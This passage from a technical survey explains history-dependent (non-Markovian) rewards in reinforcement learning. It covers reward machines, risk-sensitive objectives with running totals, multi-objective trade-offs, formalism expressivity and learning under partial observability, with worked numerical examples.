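Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose that the combined preferences follow the usual axioms of rational choice, that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences, and that the combination is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. The first and third assumptions make the combined value a weighted sum of the separate values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, with fixed weights. One step later, the two objectives have shrunk by γ₁ and γ₂, while the combined value has shrunk by a single factor γ. For the weights to stay the same, the following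 must hold:

w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

If neither weight is zero, then γ₁ = γ₂ = γ. With different discount factors, no combined per-step reward on the original state satisfies all the assumptions.

The solution is to let the weights change. After each step, the agent multiplies objective i's weight by γᵢ/γ. In the example, take γ = 0.9. The weight on work stays at 1, and the weight on play after t steps is

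y = (0.5/0.9)ᵗ.

With y in the state, the reward is 0.5y for play and 0.3 for work. At the first step y = 1, so play gives 0.5, which is more than work gives. At the second step y is about 0.56, so play gives about 0.28, and work gives more from then on. The agent now carries out the plan it made on the first day.

This takes one extra number per objective. Pitis compares it with storing the last H steps in full, which gives on the order of (|S| + |A|)ᴴ possible histories for |S| states and |A| actions. When all the discount factors are constant, as here, a step counter would be enough, since y depends only on t. The separate numbers matter when the discounts vary with the state and action.

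A drawback is that the first day's preferences then apply forever. Pitis sees this as a serious problem when the decisions stretch over generations, and suggests pulling each weight partway back toward its current starting value at every step. This uses no more memory, but makes the decisions slightly less consistent over time. The theorem matters when, for example, a household robot serves two people who differ in how much they care about the future. It doesn't affect the common practice of adding several terms and discounting them all at the same rate.

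### What a finite machine cannot track

Reward machines can only distinguish histories that a finite set of regular expressions can tell apart. *Reward Machines* says they cannot count visits to a state, for example. They also cannot express a reward for taking equal numbers of steps to the left and right, an example from Thiébaux and colleagues.

To see why this fails, suppose a machine with N states could do it. The agent can start by taking anywhere from 0 to N steps left. That makes N + 1 cases, so the machine must be in the same state in at least two of them, say i steps and j steps. If the agent then takes i steps right, the machine must give the same reward in both cases, but only the first is balanced. A time limit on episodes removes the problem, as it does for the counting task described earlier. The problem also disappears if the state includes the agent's distance from its starting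 point and the agent's moves never fail, since that distance is the count.

Goals about infinite runs are difficult for a different reason. If the goal is "keep returning to A forever", a machine can easily detect each visit, but after any finite history the agent may still succeed or fail, so there is no step at which to reward success. Brafman and colleagues avoid this by evaluating formulas only on the finite history so far.

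A reward of 1 for every visit to A does not solve the problem. Suppose a risky option has a 50% chance of putting the robot at A on every step forever and a 50% chance of breaking it before its first visit. A safe option always puts it at A on every tenth step, starting with the first. With γ = 0.9, the risky option has an expected return of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the safe one has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 1.5. The agent therefore chooses the risky option, although only the safe one is certain to meet the goal. Moving γ closer to 1 widens the gap.

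One fix is to give a reward of 1 − γ for each visit to A and to discount only after those visits. A run with infinitely many visits then returns (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1, however far apart the visits are. The safe option gets 1 and the risky one 0.5. This needs a discount that changes from step to step, as in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues. A run with only k visits returns 1 − γᵏ, so γ must be close to 1, or a long but finite series of visits will score almost as well as an infinite one.

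### Learning faster with a known machine

Adding memory makes the reward per-step, but the task may still be hard to learn. In a *Reward Machines* experiment, a simulated cheetah-like robot had to run back and forth between two points and earned a reward of 1,000 per lap. DDPG, a standard deep learning method for continuous control, received the machine state as part of its input but still did no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

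The same algorithm averaged nine laps per episode when it also learned from *counterfactual experiences*. After each step, this method computes the reward and next machine state that the same movement would have produced from every other machine state, and learns from all the results. An agent that enters the office without coffee also learns how to reach the office when it has coffee. This works because the machine state doesn't affect where an action takes the agent.

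A second method, which splits the task into one subtask for each change of machine state, reached about six laps. It trained the robot to reach each point as fast as possible, so the robot overshot before it could turn around. With the first method, the robot learned to slow down in time. The subtask method did better on another task, a straight run past a series of checkpoints with a reward only at the end. It reached the end reliably, while counterfactual experiences helped only in some runs.

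Both methods also beat the plain product on two grid worlds and a world of moving balls. They needed more computation because each real step produced many updates. When the agent was trained on all ten ball-touching tasks, average training time rose from about 3 hours to 23 hours with counterfactual experiences and 37 with subtasks.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) uses the same independence to reduce the number of steps an agent needs. Its algorithm, QR-Max, learns the effect of each action once and reuses it for every machine state, whereas an ordinary algorithm on the product learns it separately for each one.

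In a grid with 100 cells, 4 actions and 10 machine states, the ordinary approach must learn 100 × 4 × 10 = 4,000 combinations. If the agent has to try each one 39 times to know its effect, which is the paper's threshold, this takes 156,000 trials. QR-Max needs 15,600 trials to learn the 400 combinations of cell and action. It must also learn 1,000 combinations of cell and machine state, but each of these needs only one observation because the machine is deterministic.

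The measured gains were of a similar size. On a 12 × 9 office map, QR-Max needed about 24,000 steps on average to match the optimal policy, compared with 272,000 for the older algorithm it builds on. A version given the machine's rules in advance needed about 3,100. All these results assume that the agent can see the machine's current state.

### When nobody supplies the machine

An agent that hasn't been told the rule behind its history-dependent rewards can try to work out the machine from the rewards. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) do this in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* with L*, Dana Angluin's method for learning finite-state machines by asking questions.

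One of their examples is a treasure hunt. The agent finds a map, hires a guide or buys equipment, collects the treasure and sells it to a jeweler. The sequence map, guide, treasure, jeweler gives rewards of 10, 70, 95 and 180. Map, jeweler, treasure gives 10, 0 and 0, so the reward for collecting the treasure depends on what came before it.

L* uses two kinds of queries. A *membership query* returns the rewards that follow a given sequence of events. The algorithm puts these results in a table, with a row for each beginning and a column for each continuation. If "map" and "map, guide" lead to different rewards for the continuation "treasure", they must correspond to different machine states. L* treats beginnings with identical rows as the same state for now. The table defines a complete machine once adding any event to a beginning gives a row that matches an existing one, and beginnings with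 identical rows still match after the same event is added to both. An *equivalence query* then checks whether that machine is right and returns a counterexample if it isn't.

The number of queries is modest, at most on the order of k² + kmn² for k kinds of event, n machine states and counterexamples of length up to m. With five kinds of event, six states and counterexamples of length up to ten, that is around 1,800.

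In a real environment, though, one query can take many attempts, because the agent has to produce the exact sequence and its actions sometimes fail. Rens and colleagues therefore compute the plan most likely to produce that sequence, assuming that the agent already knows the transition probabilities and can restart at any time. There is also no teacher to answer the equivalence queries, so the agent acts on its current machine until a reward contradicts it. If it earns less than an expert says it should, it acts at random until it finds a contradiction.

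Noise in the rewards is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the same sequence of events gives a reward of 0.95 one day and 1 the next because market prices move. An ordinary reward machine can't output both values for that sequence. Even if no exact sequence repeats, a learning algorithm may add states to account for chance differences. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025; extended from a 2022 conference paper) lets each transition of the machine produce a range of rewards around an average.

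Their algorithm searches for the smallest machine whose averages lie within a noise limit of every reward in its set of counterexamples. When a new reward does not fit, the algorithm first adjusts the averages. If that fails, it uses a constraint solver to find a new machine, starting with one state and adding more as needed. The noise limit must be known in advance, and the noise must be small enough not to hide real differences between rewards.

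In a simulated mining task, this method learned the best policy faster than one that replayed each surprising run 20 times and averaged the results. An earlier algorithm that ignored noise kept producing larger machines until time ran out. In a farming task, exact sequences rarely repeated, so the replay method stalled for lack of samples. Without noise, all three did equally well.

Errors in detecting events are a separate problem. If a camera misses the moment when a robot picks up a part, the machine stays in the wrong state, and every later reward may be wrong. *Reward Machines* assumes perfect event detectors and acknowledges that this is unrealistic for many real tasks.

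Reward machines have more theory behind them than evidence of practical use. *Reward Machines* cites robotics projects on vision-based manipulation and four-legged walking, but its own experiments and the others described here all ran in simulation, and none of these papers describes a commercial product. Counting uses of the term "reward machine" would miss some cases, though, because an engineer who adds a "valve already checked" flag to a robot's state has built a two-state machine without necessarily calling it one.

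## Which goals stay out of reach even with complete memory?

Any reward that depends on the history can be written as a per-step reward once the state includes the whole history. But some goals don't give each history its own score, and no amount of memory is enough for those. Skalse and Abate study three families of goals: caution about risk, trade-offs between several objectives, and instructions about what must stay possible. They prove that almost no goal in any of the three has an equivalent per-step reward on the original state. Their test for equivalence is strict, because the reward must rank all memoryless policies, including random ones, in the same order as the goal does.

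Even with complete memory, a reward can't express trade-offs between expected totals. Goals about what is possible require knowledge of the environment rather than memory. Memory does let a reward express many goals about risk.

### Caution about risk

Many people would prefer a sure 5 points to a gamble that gives 11 points half the time and nothing otherwise, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this preference with a utility function f that rises more and more slowly as the return G grows. The person then maximizes the average of f(G) instead of the average of G.

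Skalse and Abate prove that no per-step reward has a return equal to f(G) when f isn't a straight line, so a designer can't build this caution into a new reward that way. If two per-step rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant.

The proof scales both rewards so that the worst state-action pair gets 0 and the best gets 1. When γ is at least 0.5, every return between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) is the discounted sum of some sequence of 0s and 1s. Suppose another pair gets x under the first reward. Repeating it forever returns x/(1 − γ), and some sequence of best and worst pairs has the same return. The second reward must also give these two sequences equal returns, so it must also give the pair x.

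Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary, but note that γ is nearly always above 0.5 in practice. Some lower limit on γ is necessary, because two rewards can otherwise rank all sequences identically without one being a scaled and shifted copy of the other. This happens with γ = 0.1 when the same three pairs have rewards (0, 0.5, 1) or (0, 0.4, 1), because the first difference between two sequences outweighs everything after it.

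A more important caveat is that the theorem covers all conceivable sequences, including those that are impossible in the environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached by only one route, the return can be transformed in any way. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward would not carry over to another environment. But any environment becomes a tree when the state includes the full history, which suggests that memory should help.

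### Keeping a running total

Suppose a two-round game has no discounting and its owner has no use for more than 10 points, so f(G) = min(G, 10). In the first round, the agent gets 0 or 6 points with equal probability. In the second, it chooses between a guaranteed 4 points and a gamble that gives 10 points or nothing with equal probability. The table gives the average of f(G) for each choice.

| Points after round one | Safe option | Gamble |
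|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 |

The agent should gamble if it has 0 points and play safe if it has 6, which averages 7.5. The agent can't do this if its state contains only the round number. Always playing safe averages 7, always gambling averages 6.5, and choosing randomly between the two falls in between.

If the state includes the running total, the reward for each step can be the change in f. Going from 6 points to 10 earns 4, and so does going from 6 to 16. These rewards add up to f(G), as in Bowling and colleagues' construction, but the agent has to remember only one number instead of its whole history.

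Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this number the *stock* and adding it to the state *stock augmentation*, a technique that Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011. The stock starts at a value c₀ that the designer chooses, and changes at each step from c to

c′ = (c + r)/γ.

Dividing by γ converts past rewards into the units of the next step. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent needs a discounted return of 10, so its stock starts at −10. After it receives a reward of 1, the stock is (−10 + 1)/0.9 = −10. The remaining 9 must come from future rewards, which are discounted by an extra factor of 0.9, so the agent still needs a discounted return of 10 measured from the next step.

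This reduction to a per-step reward works for the average of any utility f if episodes have a fixed maximum length, there is no discounting and rewards are bounded. With discounting, the preferences given by f must also stay the same when all returns are multiplied by γ. For endless episodes, Ávila Pires and colleagues require f to be continuous with a bounded slope. The shortfall below a target, min(c₀ + G, 0), meets both conditions. For other utilities, the agent may need to track a second number. According to *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Bäuerle and Rieder proved that an optimal policy needs only the state, the accumulated reward and the accumulated discount.

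The stock also makes it easy to set how much reward the agent should collect. If each apple gives a reward of 1 and f(x) = −|x|, an agent whose stock starts at −3 will collect exactly three apples, and the same agent will collect two if its stock starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent on the video game Pong that could reach various chosen scores when given different starting stocks.

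Some risk measures need a search on top of the running total. The *conditional value-at-risk* is the average return in the worst fraction τ of episodes. It is not the average of any fixed utility, but its best value equals the highest value, over all targets c, of

c + (1/τ) × (best achievable average of min(G − c, 0)).

Each target defines an ordinary problem with a running total, and an outer search compares the targets. In the two-round game with τ = 1/2, the best target is 10. The policy that gambles only when it has 0 points averages 5 points in its worst half of episodes, compared with 4 for always playing safe and 3 for always gambling.

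### Trade-offs between expected totals

Suppose a task has several per-step rewards, R₁ to R_k, and J₁ to J_k are a policy's expected returns under them. A designer might want to maximize the smallest expected return, or to maximize J₂ as long as J₁ reaches some minimum. The designer could also give J₁ strict priority and use J₂ only to break ties.

Skalse and Abate prove that if any per-step reward ranks policies the same way as such a rule, then a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k does too. This is because a policy's return is a linear function of how often it visits each state-action pair. If the rule depends only on J₁ to J_k, an equivalent reward must give equal returns to any two policies that agree on all of these. The only linear functions that do so are weighted sums of J₁ to J_k, plus a constant. The rules above are not weighted sums except in degenerate cases, such as when J₁ is the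 smaller total under every policy.

The strict-priority result holds only if random policies are included. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic, memoryless policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in J₁ between two of them, and a large enough weight on R₁ ranks them all correctly. Random policies can differ in J₁ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no weight is large enough to rank all of them correctly. An engineer who puts a weight of 1,000 on safety may therefore get what she wants in practice, even though the theorem rules out an exact match to strict priority.

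Maximizing the smaller of two totals fails more seriously. Take one state and two actions, where action A pays 1 for the first objective and action B pays 1 for the second. With γ = 0.9:

| Policy | J₁ | J₂ | Smaller total | Return under any reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 R(A) |
| Always B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 R(B) |
| A or B with equal probability at each step | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 R(A) + 5 R(B) |

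The fifty-fifty policy is the best one for this goal. But under any per-step reward, its value is the average of the other two policies' values, so it can never beat both. Setting R(A) = R(B) gives all three the same value, so the agent may settle on one of the worst policies.

A reward that depends on the full history still can't express this goal. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin once at the start and then always plays A or always plays B, depending on the result. A history-dependent reward scores each episode separately, so this policy's average score must be halfway between the scores of "always A" and "always B". The goal gives those two policies 0, so the coin-tossing policy would also have to average 0, but the goal gives it 5.

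A designer could instead ask for the smaller of the two totals in each episode to be large on average. The coin-tossing policy scores 0 on this goal because every episode is one-sided. Keeping two running totals is enough to express this goal as a per-step reward. Many everyday instructions could mean either goal.

| Each episode can be scored alone | Only the average matters |
|---|---|
| Never use more than 100 units of energy in a day | Use at most 100 units a day on average |
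| Check both doors every night | Check each door first on half of the nights |
| Give both customers something today | Give both customers the same expected amount |

Memory can help with the goals on the left but not with those on the right.

### Do these goals need a policy with memory?

Skalse and Abate suggest a plausible explanation for why maximizing the smaller total has no per-step reward, but it conflicts with a classical result. They suggest that the agent's best choice may depend on how much of each reward it has already received. If so, no per-step reward could match the goal, because a per-step reward always has an optimal memoryless policy.

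For any policy π, however much history it uses, let d(s, a) again be the average discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. Define a memoryless random policy that takes action a in state s with probability

d(s, a) / (sum of d(s, b) over all actions b).

This policy has the same d as π, so it has the same expected discounted return under every per-step reward. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits Borkar with a 1988 proof of this result. In *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023) note that textbooks have reported the result for countable states and actions for decades, and they study the continuous case.

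An agent that alternates between A and B, starting with A, gets J₁ = 5.26 and J₂ = 4.74. A memoryless agent that picks A with probability 0.526 at every step gets the same values. The two agents therefore score equally on any goal that depends only on J₁ and J₂, so such a goal never requires memory. It may require randomness, which a per-step reward also can't enforce. Skalse and Abate's theorem is unaffected, because its proof doesn't use the remark about history.

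The remark does hold if the agent's policy has to be deterministic, since memory can then replace the coin. It can also hold if the objectives have different discount factors. In Pitis's example, the best plan is to play once and then work forever. That first step makes up half of the discounted time with γ = 0.5, but only a tenth with γ = 0.9. A memoryless agent would have to play with probability 0.5 to match the first figure and 0.1 to match the second, so it can't match both.

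The two agents also match only on average. The alternating agent gets the same J₁ in every episode, while the fifty-fifty agent's total has a standard deviation of about 1.1. A goal that depends on this spread is a goal about risk.

### Constraints, variance and even coverage

Perhaps the most familiar goal of this kind is a limit on an average. Suppose a delivery robot can either drive fast, which earns a reward of 1 and uses 1 unit of energy per step, or wait, which earns and uses nothing. If it can use at most half a unit of energy per step on average, the best policy is to drive fast half the time.

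The usual remedy is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty λ on using the limited quantity. The reward becomes 1 − λ for driving and 0 for waiting. If λ is below 1, the robot always drives, and if λ is above 1, it never does. At λ = 1, all policies earn the same reward. Because no fixed λ selects the right mixture, the algorithm keeps adjusting λ during training, raising it when the robot uses too much energy and lowering it when the robot uses less than the limit. The policy can swing back and forth as λ changes, but averaging over the policies from training can recover the mixture.

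By the classical result, such constraints don't require history if the state is complete. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same argument when the agent sees only part of the state. It replaces the original problem with a model built on a summary of the past and shows that, in this model, a randomized policy using only the summary can match the expected reward and cost of any history-dependent policy.

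No reward on histories can reproduce the variance of the return G. A policy that always earns 0 has a variance of 0, and so does one that always earns 10, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives a variance of 25. A reward that scored both policies at 0 would also score the coin toss at 0, because the coin toss's score is the average of theirs. A designer can still use a running total to find the best policy for a goal that penalizes variance, because the variance of G is the smallest value of the average of (G − c)² over all numbers c. To maximize the average return minus λ times the variance, the designer can fix c, maximize the average of G − λ(G − c)², and then search for the best c, much as for the worst-case average.

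*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) proves a more general result for episodes of fixed length. If a goal depends only on the distribution of the total reward, a policy that uses only the state, the time and the reward so far can do as well as one that uses the full history. So the policy needs little memory even when the goal has no equivalent reward.

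Risk also makes it important to define the reward precisely. Many programs replace R(s, a, s′) with its average over the next state s′, which leaves expected returns unchanged. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Yu, 2018) shows with the example of a small shop that this changes the risk. If the shop has no stock and orders two items, it makes −8, 0 or 8 depending on demand, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The averaged reward is always 0, so its variance is 0 instead of 32. Ma and Yu fix this by making the whole transition, including the reward it produced, part of the next state.

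For goals like spreading visits evenly, the usual remedy is to follow the gradient of the objective. The algorithm estimates how often the current policy visits each state, computes how much the objective would improve with slightly more visits to each, and uses those numbers as a temporary per-step reward. Suppose a museum guard checks door 1 first on 70% of nights and door 2 first on 30%, and the goal is to maximize the entropy of his choice (a standard measure of unpredictability). Up to a constant, the temporary rewards are −ln 0.7 = 0.36 for door 1 and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 for door 2, so he should check door 2 first more often. At fifty-fifty the two rewards are equal and he has no reason to change. The reward stays per-step throughout training, but it changes with the policy.

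Skalse and Abate propose the same approach for trade-offs between expected totals, using smooth versions of rules such as "maximize the smallest total". Lepel and Barakat derive a gradient for goals based on cumulative prospect theory, a model from psychology in which people feel losses more strongly than gains and overweight small probabilities. In general, such methods can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists.

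### Keeping options open

Skalse and Abate use the term *modal* for goals about what could happen, such as always being able to return to the start. They write the reward for such a goal as R(s, a, τ), where τ stands for the environment's transition probabilities.

They prove that if the environment is known, an ordinary per-step reward can express the goal. The designer identifies the states that the agent can't get back from and penalizes entering them. But if the dependence on τ affects how policies are ranked, no single per-step reward works in every environment. For example, a cleaning robot may be able to leave the living room in one home but get stuck there behind a high step in another, so a reward that depends only on the room is wrong in one of them.

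Both halves of this theorem follow almost directly from the definitions. Its practical importance depends on a further argument that listing the dangerous states by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in environments the designer doesn't know. That argument is weaker when an agent trains in a simulator, where a program can compute the list. But Skalse and Abate suggest modal goals partly because simulators are imperfect. An agent that stays well away from unsafe states has some margin for error if the real world is riskier than the simulation.

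A record of the past helps only indirectly, as evidence about how the environment works. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent learns extra value functions alongside its main task. One might estimate how quickly the agent could reach an unsafe state if it tried, using a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.7. If the episode ends on arrival and moves never fail, a state one step from danger has a value of 1 and a state five steps away has a value of 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. Subtracting this value from the main reward keeps the agent away from unsafe states. They did not implement or test the method.

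### Comparing 17 ways to state a goal

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 formalisms, or ways of specifying a goal, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of memoryless policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

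The comparison confirms that it matters whether a nonlinear function is applied before or after averaging. Applying an arbitrary function to each episode's return and then averaging is as expressive as giving every history its own score. With suitable rewards, every history has a different return, so the return identifies the history. This result is mainly theoretical, because telling apart the roughly 10⁶⁰ action sequences of a 100-step episode with four actions takes about 200 bits, and a standard double-precision number has 53 bits of precision.

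Applying a function to expected totals can express goals that no score on histories can. Subramani and colleagues give the example of making an outcome happen in at least half of all episodes, with no credit for doing better. A score that favors the outcome would instead make it as likely as possible. With enough separate objectives, functions of expected totals can also express everything that scores on histories can, but this may require one objective for every combination of state, action and next state, or 400 objectives for an environment with 10 states and 4 actions.

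Of the simpler formalisms, reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express a ranking of policies that the other two can't. A temporal-logic formula is either true or false for each history, so in a deterministic environment it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order. A long-run average isn't affected by anything that happens only at the beginning. Reward machines with discounting can't express goals in which a tiny change to the policy causes a sudden jump in its value.

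Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of formalisms would be different if policies could use history. The agent that alternates between A and B and its random counterpart have the same visit frequencies, so any goal based only on those frequencies assigns both the same value. With a reward machine that gives 1 for each switch, the alternating agent gets a return of 9 and the random one gets about 4.5. Remembering the past therefore can't replace applying a function after averaging, or vice versa.

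It is debatable whether people should want the goals that only the second ability can express. If the number of possible histories is finite, any preference between distributions of histories that can't be written as an average score violates independence or continuity, two of the conditions from rational choice theory. Maximizing the smaller of two objectives' expected totals violates independence, because it rates "always A" and "always B" equally but prefers a coin toss between them. Someone who thinks only results count will see no reason to toss the coin, since one objective gets nothing either way, but someone dividing an indivisible good between two people may think fairness requires an equal chance.

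Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. They prove the results about expressiveness. Their claim about optimization is a judgment, since they did not study how hard each formalism is to solve, but there are good reasons to agree with it. The most expressive formalism is an arbitrary ranking of all policies, and with 20 states and 4 actions there are about 10¹² deterministic policies. If the ranking follows no pattern, we learn nothing about the rest by testing a million of them. Gradient methods need an objective that changes smoothly with the policy, which excludes some reasonable goals. Suppose an agent should produce an outcome in at least half of all episodes and currently does so in 20%. The gradient gives it no signal, because 21% is worth no more than 20%.

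## What goes wrong when the agent cannot see what its reward depends on?

Adding a bit or a counter to the state often makes the reward depend only on the current step, but this helps only if the agent can observe what was added. Suppose the coffee robot reaches the same visible state after two equally common histories, and somebody has ordered coffee in only one of them. Delivering coffee gives a reward of 1 if there is an open order and 0 otherwise, while tidying up always gives 0.4.

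| Policy | Open order | No order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tidy up | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always deliver | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Deliver only if there is an open order | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A memoryless agent can't tell the two histories apart, so it values delivery at 0.5, always delivers, and gets an average reward of 0.5. With one bit of memory, it could average 0.7.

The reward lost without memory depends on how common each history is. If an order is open a fraction p of the time, the memoryless agent averages p or 0.4, whichever is larger, and the agent with memory averages p + 0.4(1 − p). The gap is largest, at 0.24, when p = 0.4, and disappears when an order is always open or never open. If p is below 0.4, the memoryless agent never delivers, which is the always-or-never behavior that Gaon and Brafman describe.

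In this example, the memoryless agent at least finds the best policy available to it. Some learning algorithms don't manage even that.

### Value estimates that mix histories

Q-learning and many related methods estimate the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This goes wrong if the next state's value depends on how the agent got there. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) give an example in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* with two labeled doors, one leading to a treasure and the other to a tiger. In a slightly simplified version, the agent starts at either door with equal probability and can enter or walk to the other door. Both rooms are dark, and the agent can't leave once it enters one. It gets a reward of 1 per step in the treasure room and 0 in the tiger room.

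The agent sees only darkness in both rooms, so its reward there depends on which door it used. The best policy still needs no memory, because the agent can read the label before it enters. It should enter at the treasure door and walk away from the tiger door. With γ = 0.9, this policy returns 9 from the treasure door and 8.1 from the tiger door, or 8.55 on average.

Q-learning on the visible state does not learn this policy. Let D be its estimate of the value of being in the dark, which is some average of 10 (treasure) and 0 (tiger). Its estimated value is then 0.9D for entering through either door, and 0.9 × 0.9D = 0.81D for walking from the tiger door to the treasure door before entering. For any positive D, the agent therefore enters immediately, even at the tiger door, and its average return is only 4.5.

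Q-learning can converge to wrong values when the agent treats an incomplete summary of its history as the state. Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, assuming that the agent follows a fixed random policy and that its experience has stable long-run statistics. The learned values are correct for an imaginary MDP whose rewards and transitions are averaged over all the histories that share a summary.

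Suppose an agent learns from a summary of its history, and the probabilities of the next observation given the summary and given the full history differ by at most ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the learned values are within ε/(1 − γ)² of the best values achievable with the full history. For γ = 0.9, this bound is 100ε. Values can't exceed 10 in that case, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.1. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) gives a machine-replacement example in which Q-learning converges but the learned policy is not optimal.

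Reusing old experience can add another bias. Suppose the coffee robot now finds an open order half the time, but found one on only 20% of the visits in its stored data. Delivery then seems to be worth 0.2, so the robot tidies up for a reward of 0.4 when it could average 0.5 by delivering. Han, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, call this off-policy bias and distinguish it from fixed-point bias, which remains even if all the data come from the current policy, as in the example with the doors.

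### Learning from whole returns

Policy-gradient methods that use the whole return avoid these biases. They make an action more likely if a high return follows it. At the tiger door, entering gives a return of 0 and walking away gives 8.1, so the agent learns to walk away.

The reason is that the probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on the parameters that the agent is learning. The gradient of the average return is therefore the average of

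Σₜ (rewards from step t onward) × ∇ log π(aₜ | what the agent sees at step t)

This formula holds even when the rewards or transitions depend on the past. But the method can't use information the policy doesn't have, so the memoryless coffee robot would still average 0.5.

The main drawback of learning from whole returns is noise. Suppose an episode has 100 coffee decisions and the robot always delivers. Switching to tidying up on the first decision would lower the expected return by 0.1, but luck on the other 99 gives the return a standard deviation of about 5. It would take about 2,500 episodes just to average the noise down to the size of that effect. Many algorithms reduce this noise by adding a *critic*, a second network that estimates values. This can bring back the bias if the critic learns from its own estimates and can't distinguish the histories.

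*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* extends the formula to agents that learn what to remember. At each step, the agent chooses an action and how to update a small internal memory, and the same gradient trains both choices. The paper proves that the method converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be the best policy. The main term in its error bound grows with the episode length to the power 3.5 and shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. If episodes become twice as long, keeping this term constant would take 128 times as many episodes, although fewer may be enough in practice because this is a worst-case bound.

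The experiments covered five simulated tasks, with 10 runs of a million steps each. Two were mazes where different places look alike. The others were balancing a pole using only velocity readings, treating a patient with unobserved drug toxicity, and maintaining a machine with unobserved wear. The method used only 3 to 8 memory values and had the highest median score on every task when each run was judged by its best checkpoint. Its scores fluctuated widely in the mazes, as expected from noisy gradients. The two competing methods trained their memory to predict future observations, and the comparison didn't include a standard recurrent network trained on reward. The results are only indirect evidence about history-dependent rewards, because all five tasks hide variables that also affect what happens next.

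### Learning with and without the missing feature

Gaon and Brafman tested history-dependent rewards more directly by running Q-learning and R-max with and without access to the state of the correct reward machine. R-max explores by assuming that untested actions lead to the highest reward.

The simplest task was a slot machine with several arms, which the agent played 20 times per episode. One reward required pulling arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. With the machine state, both algorithms played optimally by the first test, after 100,000 steps. Without it, both earned no reward, because there was only one visible state and their final policies always chose the same arm in it.

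Part of this failure comes from the algorithms, not the missing memory. A policy-gradient method could learn a random memoryless policy that picks arm 1 with probability 0.8 and arm 3 with probability 0.2. An agent following this policy has a 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 8.2% chance of completing the pattern on any pull from the fifth onward. If it can earn the reward repeatedly, it averages about 1.3 rewards per episode, compared with 4 for an agent with memory.

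The second task was a 5×5 grid with two stains to clean and two pieces of fruit to collect, where moves went in the wrong direction 40% of the time. The algorithms trained for 25 million steps, and the results are averages of 11 runs. The result was clearest when the robot earned a reward for picking up fruit immediately after moving right twice. Neither algorithm earned this reward without the machine state, but both found the optimal policy within about 10 million steps with it.

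Gaon and Brafman also rewarded the robot for picking up fruit after cleaning both stains. Without the machine state, R-max made little progress and Q-learning improved erratically. But the robot's state already included the stains' locations. If cleaning a stain removes it from the state, this reward is per-step and the poor results must have another cause. When Gaon and Brafman combined the two rewards, Q-learning earned only about half of them, even with the correct machines.

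The plain algorithms sometimes beat versions that tried to learn the machine from experience. Gaon and Brafman explain that a good route through the grid may never require different actions in the same state, which is also true of the two doors. Their preliminary tests suggested that this is much less likely in larger environments.

### General remedies

Some remedies give the policy the missing information, while others only improve how it learns.

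| Remedy | Can the policy distinguish the histories? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stack the last few observations | If the relevant event is recent | Misses older events |
| Recurrent network or transformer | If it learns what to use | Needs a useful training signal |
| Explicit summary, such as the pending bit | Yes | Somebody must know the rule, or an algorithm must learn it |
| Critic with extra information | No | The information must be available in training |
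| Redistribute a late reward | No | The new reward may itself depend on history |

Stacking recent observations works if a fixed number of them contains everything relevant. In *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator*, Wang and Li (2025) replace the states of standard control tasks with observations from which an agent with memory can recover them. In one version, each observation is the sum of all states so far, so the current state is the difference between the last two observations and a stack of two is enough. In another, each observation is the change since the previous state. The current state is then the sum of all observations since the start, which an agent can track with a running total but not with a stack of fixed size.

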